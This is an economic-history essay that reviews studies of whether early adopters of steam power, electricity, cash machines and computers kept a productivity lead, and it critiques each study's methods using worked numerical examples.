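Suppose, with invented figures, that in 1850 a steam engine is worth buying for a new mill with sales above $4,000 a year. An existing water mill needs sales above $5,000 because of the cost of switching. As engines get cheaper, both thresholds fall by $1,000 each decade.

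1. In 1850 a miller opens with sales of $3,500. Steam does not pay at that size, so the miller sensibly chooses water.
2. By 1860 a new mill of the same size would choose steam, because the threshold for new mills has dropped to $3,000. The existing miller would need sales of $4,000 to justify switching, and stays with water.
3. Also in 1860, another miller opens with sales of $2,500, too little for steam, and chooses water.
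4. By 1870 the first miller has closed. The second would choose steam if starting afresh, since the threshold for new mills is now $2,000, but an existing mill still needs $3,000. The second miller is now stuck just as the first was.

In the model, millers know that engines will get cheaper and that switching will be costly, but some still open with water power because they are small. A mill that starts small and then grows can get stuck with water power without anyone having made a mistake.

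In the simulations, steam reaches 30 per cent of mills in 1854 if water mills can switch freely, but not until 1877 if they cannot switch at all. The real industry was between these two cases. In 1850, about a third of the mills that would have chosen steam if they were starting new still used water.

Switching costs do not always slow a technology down this much. Hornbeck and colleagues simulated two technologies, each eventually used by half of all firms. One, like steam, had high fixed costs and low running costs, and took 16 years to get close to its final share. The other had low fixed costs and higher running costs, and got there within a year, although firms faced the same kind of switching costs. It spread faster because small entrants chose it immediately, so they never became the next generation of firms stuck with the old technology. Hornbeck and colleagues suggest that cloud computing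 and large language models resemble this second technology.

### French cotton mills and the cost of being early

American millers had to replace only their source of power. French cotton spinners had to invent a new kind of workplace. Juhász, Squicciarini and Voigtländer (2020), in *Technology Adoption and Productivity Growth*, a working paper that a journal published in 2024, examined how productive these workplaces were. Before mechanisation, women mostly spun cotton at home, one thread at a time. The new machines spun many threads at once and usually needed water power, so owners had to build factories and bring workers into them. (French spinners relied mainly on water until at least 1840, so this is evidence about mechanised factories in the age of steam, not about steam engines.)

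Juhász and colleagues compared a survey of 340 spinning mills in 1806 with a census of 528 around 1840. Every mill in both sources had already mechanised, so the comparison shows what happened after adoption. Output per worker more than doubled, a rise of 82 per cent when measured as a difference in logarithms.

Most of the improvement came at the bottom of the distribution. Productivity at the 10th percentile rose by 3.9 per cent a year, compared with 1.0 per cent at the 90th. In 1806 the mill at the 90th percentile produced 8.7 times as much per worker as the one at the 10th, but by 1840 it produced only 3.2 times as much. By then nearly all the weak mills had closed rather than improved, and better ones had opened.

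Juhász and colleagues also looked at metallurgy and paper making to check whether this was happening throughout French industry. Both were adopting British technology too, such as coal-fired furnaces and paper machines, but they had worked in plants for centuries and could fit the new equipment into them. In both industries, productivity rose among plants at every level, not mainly among the least productive. Their plants were also more likely to survive.

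| Industry and year of first survey | Growth in output per worker by about 1840 (log difference × 100) | Plants that survived (%) | Survival where a commune had only one plant (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotton spinning, 1806 | 82 | 5 | 13 |
| Metallurgy, 1811 | 68 | 38 | 53 |
| Paper making, 1794 | 33 | 12 | 25 |

The last column covers communes, the smallest French administrative areas, that started with one plant in the industry. A plant counts as surviving if the commune still had one in that industry around 1840, whoever owned it. Cotton has the lowest survival rate on this measure too, which suggests that many early mill buildings were of little use even to a new owner in the same trade.

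The comparison of older and younger mills gives the clearest evidence that being early was a disadvantage. Half the spinning mills in the 1806 survey were no more than about three years old, and these younger mills were 58 per cent more productive than the older ones. The advantage was about as large after Juhász and colleagues allowed for the type of machine, the number of spindles per worker and the size of the mill. If practice with the machines had mattered most, the older mills should have been ahead. Some of the worst early mills had presumably closed before the survey, which should also have favoured the older group. Juhász and colleagues valued every mill's yarn at standard prices, so the low prices that young firms often charge cannot distort the result. By 1840 younger mills no longer had an advantage, and younger metallurgy plants had none at either date.

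Their explanation is that later builders knew more about how to lay out a mill. Cotton had to flow continuously from machine to machine, and power had to reach every floor. The building had to be wide enough for one worker to attend two back-to-back spinning machines, and strong enough to withstand their vibration. It also needed plenty of daylight, and the cotton dust filling its tall floors was a fire risk. An owner could quickly adopt a better way to run the machines but could do little about a mill built in the wrong shape.

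Juhász and colleagues found floor plans for 59 of these mills and measured how square each was by dividing its shorter side by its longer one, so a square building scores 1 and one twice as long as it is wide scores 0.5. Mills built before 1820 had up to seven storeys and scored from about 0.1 to 1. Later ones mostly had around three storeys and scored near 0.5. Mills close to that later standard were the most likely to survive until 1840. The sample is small, probably favours large, well-known mills, and measures survival rather than productivity. But the pattern is what one would expect if early owners were guessing at the best design and later ones had seen what worked.

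The knowledge seems to have spread locally at first. In 1806, spinning mills close to one of the most productive mills in France tended to be much more productive, even compared with others in the same département. By 1840 the relationship was less than a fifth as strong, and it was always weak in metallurgy and paper. Good locations could produce a similar pattern, but Juhász and colleagues found the same relationship when they looked only at mills that had opened before their highly productive neighbour, and so could not have moved there to learn from it.

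Other explanations for the disappearance of weak mills are harder to rule out, because the two surveys are 34 years apart and much happened in between, including most of Napoleon's blockade of British trade. But the pattern holds within regions, in both northern and southern France, which the blockade affected differently, and among mills with at least ten workers. The check on size matters because small workshops using early machines might otherwise account for the unproductive mills of 1806.

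The French mills do not fit the productivity J-curve well, because many early spinners seem to have reorganised badly and closed before they could reach any later gains. Some early mills did survive to 1840, and they had been considerably more productive in 1806 than those that closed, so an early owner who happened on a good design had a better chance of surviving.

### New firms on old sites

Both studies show much more replacement than catch-up. In the United States, the firms that lost out were mostly users of the old technology, while in France later users of the new technology replaced early ones. Neither study follows groups of early and late adopters year by year to measure the gap between them.

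About four in five American mills disappeared from the record every decade, whatever power they used, so turnover alone doesn't show that steam-powered entrants displaced incumbents. Entrants did push out some incumbents. In counties with notably less water power, for instance, the entry rate in the 1850s was about 33 per cent higher and the survival rate about 24 per cent lower. But steam spread largely because mills were always opening and closing, and each new group was more likely to choose it. In an industry where firms last longer, the same technology would probably spread more slowly and depend more on incumbents switching.

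Water mills could catch up by switching to steam. Those that switched increased their horsepower by more than 50 per cent on average, while those that stayed with water added 7 per cent. Part of that difference is probably due to selection, since many millers switched because they needed more power than their river could supply. In France, 5 per cent of the original 340 spinning mills survived, or about 17 mills, which is too few to show much about how well survivors learned.

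Some of what looks like replacement may be a change of owner. Hornbeck and colleagues count a mill as closed if its ownership changed completely, though not if a son took over from his father. In 1865 Jehiel Towner sold the Canal Mill in Erie, Pennsylvania, to the firm Oliver & Bacon, which immediately converted it to steam. Under their rule, this counts as one firm closing and another opening, even though the same mill switched to steam.

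This distinction helps in reading recent work on Scotland that seems to contradict the American findings. Hinrichs (2026), in *Leapfrogging or Path Dependence?*, used a military map from 1747 to 1755 to locate about 1,200 water mills and traced what happened to the sites and their parishes. Each additional mill in 1755 led to about 8 per cent more population growth in a parish by 1891, and the effect was strongest as steam spread. Parishes with more old mills also had more steam engines outside collieries by 1800. Hinrichs concludes that steam did not let new places leapfrog the old centres of water power.

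The Scottish evidence measures the population of places, not productivity. About 62 per cent of the 1755 mills were still in use around 1850, but Hinrichs counts a mill as surviving if any mill stood within 500 metres of the original, whoever owned it. The Scottish results therefore do not conflict with the American results on firms.

American counties adopted steam sooner if they had less water power, whereas Scottish parishes adopted it sooner if they had more water mills. This may be because Scottish mill owners often used steam alongside water power, running engines in dry seasons or to pump water back into the mill pond, so their existing dams and channels kept their value. Only about 1 per cent of the American mills reported using both. The studies also cover different industries, since the Scottish data on engines and factories include textiles and the American data cover only flour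 and lumber.

The American results may also apply less well to firms with wider markets. Flour spoiled and lumber was expensive to move, so most mills sold to people nearby, and the median county had about ten mills in each industry. In 1880 about 95 per cent of flour mills ground grain that customers brought in. A mill with lower costs could take business from its neighbours but not from distant mills. In a national market, an early steam user might have grown large enough to dominate, or weak water mills might have closed sooner. The French evidence suggests that local markets don't fully explain replacement, because merchants traded cotton yarn over long distances and most early spinning mills still disappeared. American flour milling began to concentrate in Minneapolis only in the 1880s, after the period covered by the surviving census returns, when new milling methods had produced flour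 that kept longer.

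## Did the factories that electrified first stay ahead?

A mill owner who changed from water to steam could keep the same shafts and belts. Electric motors could turn the old shafts too, but they were most profitable in a factory without shafts, and few owners could remove the shafts without rearranging or rebuilding the factory. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, traced this change through the reports of engineers and factory owners of the time.

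### From one engine to a motor on every machine

In a steam-powered factory of the 1880s, a single engine turned a line shaft that ran the length of the ceiling. Belts connected the line shaft to shorter shafts, and those to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the line shaft. More belts ran through holes in the ceiling to drive machines on the floors above, and fires spread through the same holes. All the shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and a breakdown could stop a whole room or the entire factory.

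Electric motors entered factories in three forms.

1. With *line shaft drive*, the owner replaced the steam engine with a motor and left everything else alone. At the Ponemah textile mill in Connecticut, one motor drove 1,200 looms this way.
2. With *group drive*, each of several motors turned a short shaft that served one group of machines. One department could then run while the others stood still. General Electric's works at Schenectady, New York, had 43 such motors by the early 1890s.
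3. With *unit drive*, every machine had its own motor, and the shafts disappeared.

Energy savings were a minor benefit of electrification. Group drive typically cut coal use by 20 to 25 per cent, but energy made up only about 0.5 to 3 per cent of production costs, so this saved less than 1 per cent of the total. The superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works said he would have installed motors even if they had used several times as much power as shafts and belts.

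The larger benefits came from rearranging the factory. Without shafts, owners could place machines in the order they were used, and workers spent less time carrying materials. Cranes could travel through the space that belts had filled. Lighting improved, and machines ran at steadier speeds. The US Government Printing Office fitted forty more presses into the same building. In 1901 the engineer F. B. Crocker reported that factories often got 20 or 30 per cent more output from the same floor space, machinery and workers. Those figures came from manufacturers, and the ones whose motors had disappointed them were probably less likely to report their results at technical meetings.

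Unit drive spread slowly, partly because it needed far more motor capacity. Ten machines that each need up to 5 horsepower, but rarely all at once, might share one 8-horsepower motor. With unit drive, they need ten motors totalling 50 horsepower. Toolmakers also had to redesign their machines, and in 1901 they still built most of them for belts. Devine concludes that unit drive became the usual method only after the First World War, more than thirty years after the first factory used an electric motor.

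An early start could therefore leave a factory with an outdated kind of electric power. In 1909, factories' own generators powered 64 per cent of their motor capacity, but by 1919 electric utilities powered 57 per cent of it. Utilities found it harder to sell to factories with their own generators than to firms putting up new buildings, because few owners would scrap equipment that still worked. One shoe factory in Maine used electric line shaft drive until 1962. A researcher who knew only that it used electricity could not distinguish it from a factory with a motor on every machine.

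### North Carolina's cotton mills

In *Gains from factory electrification*, Damron (2025) used the published reports of North Carolina's Department of Labor and Printing in place of the destroyed census returns. The reports cover 714 cotton mills between 1905 and 1926, and Damron linked each mill's entries from year to year. In 1905, 5 per cent of the mills used electricity and 82 per cent used steam. By 1926, 83 per cent used electricity.

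On average, labour productivity was 13 per cent higher in electrified mills than in the others, and TFP was 12 per cent higher. To deal with selection, Damron added mill fixed effects and allowed for changes that affected all mills in a given year. A separate comparison, without mill fixed effects, splits the electrified mills into those that used only electricity and those that combined it with steam or water. In the table, a log difference of 10 is roughly 10 per cent.

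| Comparison (log difference × 100) | Output | Output per worker | TFP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same mill, after electrifying and before | 13 | 10 | 9 |
| Fully electric mills and non-electric mills | 34 | 10 | 11 |
| Partly electric mills and non-electric mills | 64 | 1 | 3 |

The first row suggests that only a small part of the electrified mills' advantage came from better mills buying motors first. Most of the 13 per cent remained when Damron compared each mill with itself over time. A mill's productivity also did not predict whether it would electrify by the next report. Larger mills were more likely to electrify, since they could spread the fixed cost over more output. Mills that ran only on steam were about 8 percentage points more likely to switch by the next report than those that ran only on water power, which cost very little to keep using.

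The estimates are imprecise, however, with standard errors that imply gains of anywhere from about 3 to 19 per cent in labour productivity and from 1 to 17 per cent in TFP. The reports also give the value of output, not the quantity, so part of the measured gain could come from higher prices or more expensive cloth. Electrified mills seem to have earned about 7 per cent more per pound of cotton used, although this estimate is too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

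More machinery explains little of the gain. Mills that electrified had about 7 per cent more spindles per worker afterwards, but TFP, which accounts for spindles and horsepower, rose almost as much as output per worker. The mills also did not run more night shifts. Damron infers that the gain came mainly from rearranging the mill. That fits Devine's account, but the reports contain no floor plans to confirm the inference.

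The partly electric mills support the same explanation. They had almost twice the output of non-electric mills but were hardly more productive. Many had presumably added motors to a building that still had its engine and shafts. But the comparison doesn't include mill fixed effects, so partly and fully electric mills may have differed in other ways. "Fully electric" also describes only a mill's source of power, so the group would include a mill that bought all its electricity and used it to turn the old line shafts.

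New mills adopted electricity sooner than old ones, and after 1915 the great majority opened with it. Of the 136 mills that entered after 1919, only 19 opened without it, and some of those had obvious reasons. Three had bought an existing factory instead of building one, and five were in towns where no other mill had electricity. As with steam, owners of working equipment were slower to switch than newcomers, who could start afresh, but with electricity most of the old mills had also switched within about twenty years.

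### What the mills leave open

Damron's study shows that electrifying helped mills, but not whether the mills that electrified first stayed ahead. The main estimate averages over all the years after a mill switched, so it does not separate the first year of electric power from the tenth. It also does not compare a mill that electrified in 1908 with one that electrified in 1922, after both had electricity.

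It also provides little evidence about the pioneers. The reports give no output figures before 1912, so we can't compare output before and after electrification for mills that already used electricity by then. The 10 per cent gain therefore comes from mills that switched between 1912 and 1926. The test of whether productive mills electrified sooner has the same limit, so it can't show whether the first adopters were unusually productive or unproductive.

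But the same limit makes the study more informative about late adopters. Mills that switched after 1912 still gained about 10 per cent, so earlier adoption by other mills had not removed the benefit. If every mill gained the same amount whenever it switched, an early electrifier would have been 10 per cent ahead of nearly all its rivals in 1905, but of only about one in six by 1926. To stay ahead of the other electrified mills, it would have needed some further advantage, such as a better layout or more years of practice. The reports could probably show whether early electrifiers kept a lead, since they record when each mill switched and what it produced up to 1926. Researchers could compare the mills that were electrified in 1926 by how long they had used electricity, and check how many early electrifiers had closed by then.

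Damron also studied factories outside textiles, which are harder to follow because many reported under different names in different years. Electrified factories were more productive there too, but the difference was smaller among factories that Damron could follow over time. Damron suggests that established factories could not redesign themselves as thoroughly as new ones, but selection could explain the smaller difference equally well.

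### Did the gains take decades?

In the best-known account of electrification, productivity gains came long after factories began using electric motors. *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (David, 2000) restates an argument David first made in 1990, when economists were puzzled that computers had done so little for productivity. Electric motors supplied about 5 per cent of the power that drove American factory machinery in 1899 and 11 per cent in 1904, and their share did not pass half until around 1920. Productivity took off only after that, and David found that its growth was closely associated with the spread of unit drive, in which each machine has its own motor.

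*General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* (David and Wright, 2003) reports that total factor productivity in American manufacturing grew by less than 1 per cent a year for about three decades, then by more than 5 per cent a year between 1919 and 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main industry groups, which suggests a common cause.

David and Wright attribute the long wait mostly to old steam-powered factories that still worked. Replacing them was not profitable, so owners added electric motors and got only part of the benefit. The price of electricity from utilities fell substantially between 1914 and 1917, and in the 1920s firms invested heavily in new plants. Many of these were single-storey buildings, with machines laid out in the order of production and walls that no longer had to support heavy shafting.

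David and Wright credit changes in the labour market as well as electricity. Mass immigration from Europe ended with the First World War and the laws that followed, and real hourly wages in industry were 50 to 70 per cent higher after 1920 than ten years earlier. Employers became choosier about whom they hired, and workers changed jobs less often. David and Wright argue that these changes and electrification reinforced each other, since a factory with a continuous flow of work depends more on reliable workers.

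A rough calculation with Damron's figures also suggests that switching to electricity accounted for only a small part of manufacturing's TFP growth in the 1920s. Motors' share of factory power rose by about 25 percentage points over the decade. If switching raised a factory's TFP by 9 per cent, that would add little more than 2 per cent to the TFP of manufacturing as a whole, which rose by 76 per cent. Cotton mills may be untypical, and a share of horsepower is not a share of factories, but the difference is too large for such details to explain. Most of the growth must have come from factories that already had motors and learned to use them better, from new plants, or from causes unrelated to electricity. If the learning mattered most, knowing when a factory first bought a motor would be little help in predicting its relative productivity in 1929.

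Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues (2020), in *Powering Up Productivity*, a working paper that they revised in 2024, dispute that the gains had to be slow. They used census tables for 142 industries in 134 urban areas, mostly single counties, between 1890 and 1940. Before utilities could send power over long distances, electricity was cheap mainly near hydroelectric plants, and it mattered most to industries that needed a lot of power. Their method combines the two facts:

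productivity growth = γ × (industry's power needs in 1890) × (hydroelectric plant within 70 km) + industry effect + county effect + error

γ measures the effect of cheap electricity. The industry effect removes changes that affected an industry in every county, and the county effect removes changes that affected all industries in a given county.

In an invented example, productivity near a hydroelectric plant grows by 30 per cent in flour milling, which needs a lot of power, and by 15 per cent in clothing, which needs little. Far from any plant, it grows by 20 and 12 per cent. Flour milling therefore outpaces clothing by 15 points near a plant and by 8 points far from one, and the 7-point difference is the method's estimate of the effect of cheap electricity.

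Fiszbein and colleagues compared an industry at the 75th percentile of power needs with one at the 25th. By 1900, being near a hydroelectric plant had raised labour productivity in the industry with greater power needs by 4 per cent relative to the other. The figure reached about 11 per cent by 1920 and stayed there until 1940. Within about ten years of electricity's arrival, the affected industries also used more capital per worker, employed fewer craftsmen and more low-skilled production workers, and had a wider range of occupations.

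To reconcile this with David's account, they repeated the analysis ignoring location and simply compared industries that used a lot of power with those that used less, across the whole country. This time, the gains did not appear until 1930. They argue that electricity brought gains quickly wherever it was cheap, but it was cheap in so few places that national figures hardly changed for decades. On this view, the price of power held most factories back, rather than the difficulty of reorganising. A cotton mill in Columbia, South Carolina, was able to use electric motors as early as 1894. It opened with seventeen of them because the site made it impractical to connect the mill mechanically to its water wheels.

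The evidence for gains is stronger for 1920 than for 1900. The main results rely on a 1912 map of hydroelectric plants. When Fiszbein and colleagues used only counties that had a plant in 1900, the results became much noisier, though gains were still visible by 1920. They observed industries within counties, not individual factories. Productivity in a county's flour mills could have risen quickly because new electric mills opened and old ones closed, even if no existing mill reorganised quickly. Their results are therefore compatible with David and Wright's claim that old factories held electrification back.

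Damron's evidence suggests that both obstacles were real. In industries other than textiles, factories within 30 km of a hydroelectric station were more likely to have electricity, which supports Fiszbein and colleagues' account. New cotton mills adopted electricity well before most old mills in the same state, and mills that kept their old engines beside the new motors gained little. Both findings about mills suggest that the cost of replacing an old plant was also an obstacle.

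How to interpret a gap between early and late adopters depends on which obstacle mattered more. A factory that electrified late because power lines had not reached it might be as well run as any other and could catch up soon after it was connected, but one that was late because of its building would still have the same building after connection.

The lead that Fiszbein and colleagues found lasted at least twenty years after 1920, but it may have persisted because industries near the old hydroelectric plants still had cheaper power, rather than because they adopted early. As late as 1947, manufacturers more than 70 km from those plants paid about 1 cent more per kilowatt-hour, a difference of roughly half the average price at the time. An early start also did not lead to heavy use, since the few industries that had begun using electricity by 1890 tended to use it less intensively than others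 in 1920.

### Cotton moves south

New England built its cotton industry around water and then steam power, decades before most southern mills opened. By 1929, electricity bought from utilities supplied 77 per cent of the power in North Carolina's cotton mills and 41 per cent in those of Massachusetts, according to census figures cited by Damron. Damron suggests that the South's late start made electricity easier to adopt, because so many of its mills were new. Power companies also helped. From 1905, the Southern Power Company invested in cotton mills so it could sell them electricity.

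This looks like new mills in one region replacing old mills in another. But the two percentages exaggerate the difference in technology, because they leave out electricity that mills generated themselves. Overall, the use of electricity in manufacturing followed similar trends in the two states. A Massachusetts mill with its own generator could have been fully electrified without buying any power, and might have been among the first to electrify.

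The figures also don't show that electricity caused the move. Southern mills paid lower wages, which would have drawn the industry south in any case. Damron claims only that one region could leapfrog another because the gains from electricity were large and old mills were slow to switch. Testing that claim would require comparing the productivity of northern and southern mills, including northern mills that had electrified early.

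### Swiss districts that electrified early

In Switzerland, the places that electrified first kept their lead for more than a century. Brey (2021), in *The Long-run Gains from the Early Adoption of Electricity*, studied 178 districts covering the whole country. The study again compares places rather than firms, and it measures employment and income, not productivity.

The Swiss case comes unusually close to an experiment. Imported coal was too expensive for generating electricity, so the Swiss used water power, and until about 1900 electricity had to be used close to where it was generated. Some districts happened to have rivers with the right bends and slopes. Brey measured each district's potential using a later government survey of more than 1,000 possible sites. In 1880, districts with high potential were no more developed than the others and had not been growing faster. They also had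 no more power from water mills, which could not exploit these sites.

The advantage was also brief. The longest transmission line in the country was 35 km in 1901, 72 km in 1904 and 135 km by 1908. By 1929 at the latest, districts that had electrified early no longer used more electricity per worker than other districts.

The early districts kept their lead after that point, which suggests that the amount of electricity was not all that mattered. They had moved quickly from farming into manufacturing before 1900, and they continued to pull away during the first half of the twentieth century. Today they are still more industrial and have higher incomes. The chemical industry is the most striking case, because several of its new processes needed large amounts of electricity. Brey estimates that early electrification explains more than 70 per cent of how the industry is distributed across Switzerland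 today, although the estimate does not allow for knock-on effects in the rest of the economy.

Brey's preferred explanation is education. In districts that got electricity early, the best schoolchildren soon did better in mathematics and general knowledge. Apprenticeships and technical schools expanded faster, voters gave more support to national spending on education, and inventors took out more patents. There is a strong case that early electricity caused the lasting difference, since geography decided which districts got it. It is less clear that education was the reason, because schools could have improved partly as a result of industry having already made these districts richer, and a cluster of chemical firms could have sustained itself for reasons other than education.

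Even so, the Swiss results suggest why a place might keep a lead that its firms lose. When a factory closes, its trained workers, local schools and suppliers mostly remain, and the next firm to open there can use them without taking on the outdated machinery. A single firm can't keep its skills and shed its old machinery so easily, because it has to pay to replace the machinery and its skilled workers can leave. The mill parishes of Scotland, which kept growing in the steam age whoever owned the mills, may have had a similar advantage.

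Places do not always keep their lead. Brey cites research by Franck and Galor showing that French areas with more steam engines by the 1860s later fell behind, apparently because they stuck with the industries and methods of the steam age. He also cites a study of American farming areas that received electricity between 1930 and 1960, where early access did little for the local economy outside agriculture. The Swiss districts adopted electricity when it was new and the locations of entire industries were not yet settled, which may be why such a short head start mattered so much. It is unknown whether the firms that first used electricity there also stayed ahead, because Brey's data cover districts, not firms.

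## Did firms that computerised first stay ahead?

The reports on North Carolina's mills reveal little about the first mills to use electricity. Researchers can learn more about the first banks to install cash machines, because they can date a bank's first machine and follow its accounts for years. The cash machine is also a simple kind of computerisation that does a job bank clerks used to do. Any bank can buy one, so if the first banks to use them stayed ahead, it can't be because their rivals were unable to get the equipment.

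### Cash machines at American banks

*Rewards to Investors in Innovative Information Technology Applications* (Dos Santos and Peffers, 1995) followed 2,534 US banks from 1971 to 1983. Banks that installed cash machines between 1971 and 1973 gained market share and kept it for a long time, while those that installed them between 1974 and 1979 gained none. Early adoption also brought a lasting increase in income.

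The study's subtitle calls the two groups "first movers and early followers", so even the second group was fairly early. Yet banks that waited a few years missed the gain in market share. One likely reason is that people seldom change banks. The first bank in a town to install a machine could attract customers who wanted one, and a second bank offering one three years later gave them no reason to move again.

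"A long time" means twelve years at most, because the data end in 1983. Selection may also explain some of the gains, since a bank willing to buy an unfamiliar machine in 1971 may have been expanding in other ways that won customers. Market share and income also don't measure productivity, since a bank can win its neighbour's customers without serving them more cheaply.

### Spanish savings banks and the value of being first

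In *The Returns to Early Adoption of Information Technologies* (2024), Gómez and Palomas try to separate the advantage of having more IT from the advantage of adopting it before others. They study 76 Spanish savings banks between 1988 and 2004, 11 of which were early adopters.

| | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Cash machines per branch, early adopters | 0.60 | 1.33 |
| Cash machines per branch, late adopters | 0.51 | 1.26 |
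| Estimated extra return on assets of early adopters (percentage points) | 0.16 | 0.33 |

Late adopters had 15 per cent fewer machines per branch than early adopters at the start but only 5 per cent fewer at the end. Yet the early adopters' estimated advantage in profit doubled, from €16 million to €33 million a year for a bank with €10 billion of assets. The later figure is about a third of 1 per cent of assets, which is large because banks often earn only about 1 per cent on their assets.

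The logic of the decomposition is easiest to see in a simplified formula. Suppose one more machine per branch adds b percentage points to a late adopter's return on assets, and b + c points to an early adopter's. If early adopters have E machines per branch and late adopters have L, then

early adopters' advantage = b × (E − L) + c × E

The first term is the advantage of level, which comes from having more machines, and the second is the advantage of order, which comes from earning more with each machine. If b stayed the same, the advantage of level shrank by about a fifth over the period, as E − L fell from 0.09 to 0.07, so only the advantage of order could have grown. We would expect it to grow if early firms captured the best sites or the most loyal customers.

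The doubling is less impressive than it looks, because the same formula can produce it without any growth in the benefit of being early. If c is 0.25 throughout, c × E is 0.15 at the start and 0.33 at the end, close to the published estimates. The method multiplies a roughly constant benefit by the number of machines per branch, and early adopters had more than twice as many at the end as at the start.

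The early adopters' higher profits may have had nothing to do with cash machines. Suppose these 11 banks were in richer towns and always earned 0.25 points more than other savings banks. Under a formula that ties their advantage to machines per branch, the extra profit could appear to come from cash machines and to grow, although the true difference never changed. Estimating c separately for the first and last few years would be a better test of whether early adopters pulled further ahead.

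The group also had only 11 banks, so if one of them earned 2 percentage points more than usual for an unrelated reason, the group's average would rise by 0.18 points. That is more than the entire advantage estimated for the start of the period.

The Spanish evidence is therefore reasonable for a lasting lead but weak for a widening one. Late adopters nearly matched early ones in machines, yet the difference in profit showed no sign of closing. Together with the American results, this suggests that being first can be profitable for a long time in a business where customers rarely leave. Neither study shows that early adopters became more efficient.

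### Returns that took years to appear

Most large firms acquired computers gradually, so adoption is generally harder to date than it is for cash machines. Productivity studies therefore usually measure how much computing equipment a firm has, or how quickly it is adding more, rather than when it started using computers.

The best-known of these studies, *Computing Productivity* (Brynjolfsson and Hitt, 2003), examined 527 large US firms between 1987 and 1994. Over one year, firms that added computers increased their output by about as much as the computers cost to use. Over five to seven years, the contribution to output was up to five times as large. Brynjolfsson and Hitt concluded that firms got the full benefit of computers only if they also made large, slow investments in things like reorganisation, an idea that Brynjolfsson later developed into the productivity J-curve.

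A draft of the article, which Brynjolfsson and Hitt (2000) wrote using a slightly larger sample, sets out the method. They first calculated each firm's growth in total factor productivity without counting computers as an input. They then related it to the growth of the firm's computer stock:

productivity growth without computers = e × growth of computer stock + other influences

Here e is the percentage by which output rises when a firm has 1 per cent more computing equipment. The firms' computer costs were about 1 per cent of output, so e should be about 0.01 if computers earn the same return as other inputs. A higher e means that adding computers was associated with a rise in true productivity. Brynjolfsson and Hitt repeated the calculation for changes over periods of one to seven years.

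| Years over which growth is measured | e, simple estimate | e, with instrumental variables |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.010 | 0.020 |
| 2 | 0.014 | 0.028 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.034 |
| 4 | 0.023 | 0.023 |
| 5 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| 6 | 0.024 | 0.023 |
| 7 | 0.028 | 0.036 |

The simple estimates rise as the period measured gets longer, apart from a dip at three years, but they are imprecise. Only 488 observations cover seven years, and the true seven-year figure could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to 0.057. A different method gave a smoother rise, from 0.009 over one year to 0.044 over seven. It leaves labour out of the equation because firms hire in response to the same conditions that lead them to buy computers.

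The rise in e could instead come from errors in the data on computers. A firm's computer stock may change so little in a year that counting errors are larger than the change. That would push short-run estimates towards zero and leave long-run ones closer to the truth, so e would seem to rise even if computers raised productivity immediately. Brynjolfsson and Hitt argue against this because they still found an upward trend with instrumental variables, which should correct for such errors. But that trend is hard to see in the draft's main table, where the corrected one-year estimate is already twice the uncorrected one and the five-year estimate is no higher. Some of the apparent delay may therefore come from poor measurement. Even so, nearly all the corrected estimates are well above 0.01, so the evidence that computers were associated with higher productivity is stronger than the evidence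 that the gains took seven years.

Another possibility is that firms were spending on technology that the data missed. The figures covered only hardware, and Brynjolfsson and Hitt cite an industry estimate that software and running costs could be up to five times the cost of the hardware. After a rough adjustment for equipment and staff counted under other headings, an extra dollar of computing still brought in about $1.80 over the long run, instead of the expected $1. Uncounted technology could explain the rest only if firms had spent about another $6.50 for every dollar of hardware. Brynjolfsson and Hitt considered this implausible and thought organisational changes accounted for much of the difference.

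To see how large a lead these returns could produce, suppose two identical firms start with the same computers. One adds to its stock by 25 per cent a year, roughly the average rate at the time, and the other by 10 per cent. After seven years, the first has almost two and a half times as much computing equipment. Using the draft's simple seven-year estimate, it would produce about 2.5 per cent more than its rival with the same labour and other capital. About 0.9 points of that would be the normal return on its extra computers, leaving a productivity lead of about 1.6 per cent. That is small compared with the usual differences within an industry, where the plant at the 75th percentile of TFP is often 70 per cent ahead of the plant at the 25th.

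The calculation also assumes that the slower firm never speeds up. Brynjolfsson and Hitt found that firms gained more as they kept investing, but did not compare firms that computerised in 1970 with firms that computerised in 1985, so their results can't show whether a late starter would eventually make the same gains.

The earliest users might have fallen behind because their older systems were hard to replace. By the late 1980s, many firms were moving from mainframes, large central computers with simple terminals, to networks of personal computers. Brynjolfsson and Hitt assumed that a firm with such a network could add computers easily, while a firm that relied on mainframes would first have to go through a slow and costly conversion. A company that had computerised thoroughly in the 1960s would probably have relied on mainframes. Brynjolfsson and Hitt used this difference as an instrument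 to predict which firms would buy more computers, and did not test whether mainframe users lost their lead. The cost of conversion closely resembles the switching cost that kept American millers using water wheels.

### The same computers, different results

Brynjolfsson and Hitt describe a study by Diewert and Smith of a wholesaler that introduced a computer system to manage its stock and then changed how it handled goods. Its total factor productivity grew by more than 9 per cent a quarter. The firm held much less of each product, but its total stock hardly fell because it began carrying more products. Judged by total stock alone, the computers might have appeared to achieve very little.

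*Beyond computation* (2000), a review by the same two economists, groups computers with the electric motor and the telegraph, which helped firms operate across long distances. With each technology, some of the most valuable changes were in how people organised work. For computers, this often meant giving employees more authority to make decisions. According to AcaWiki's *Beyond the productivity paradox*, a summary of a 1998 article by Brynjolfsson and Hitt, firms that combined computers with decentralised work were about 5 per cent more productive than firms that had neither. Firms that bought computers without changing how they organised work could be worse off than if they had bought none.

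Economists call two investments complementary when each is worth more with the other. As an invented example, suppose computers alone lower a firm's output by 1 per cent, decentralising alone raises it by 1 per cent, and doing both raises it by 5 per cent. An average return on computers can then be misleading, because a researcher who compared firms only by whether they had computers would average a 1 per cent loss at some firms with a 5 per cent gain at others.

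Bresnahan, Brynjolfsson and Hitt looked for such combinations across US firms in *Information Technology, Workplace Organization, and the Demand for Skilled Labor* (2002). They found that firms tended to adopt computers, reorganisation and new products and services together, and that each was associated with larger productivity gains when combined with the others. Firms that adopted all three also tended to employ more skilled workers. A rival can't simply buy such a combination. However, the pattern does not prove that computers and reorganisation caused the higher productivity, because an unusually capable manager might have introduced both and also run the firm better in other ways.

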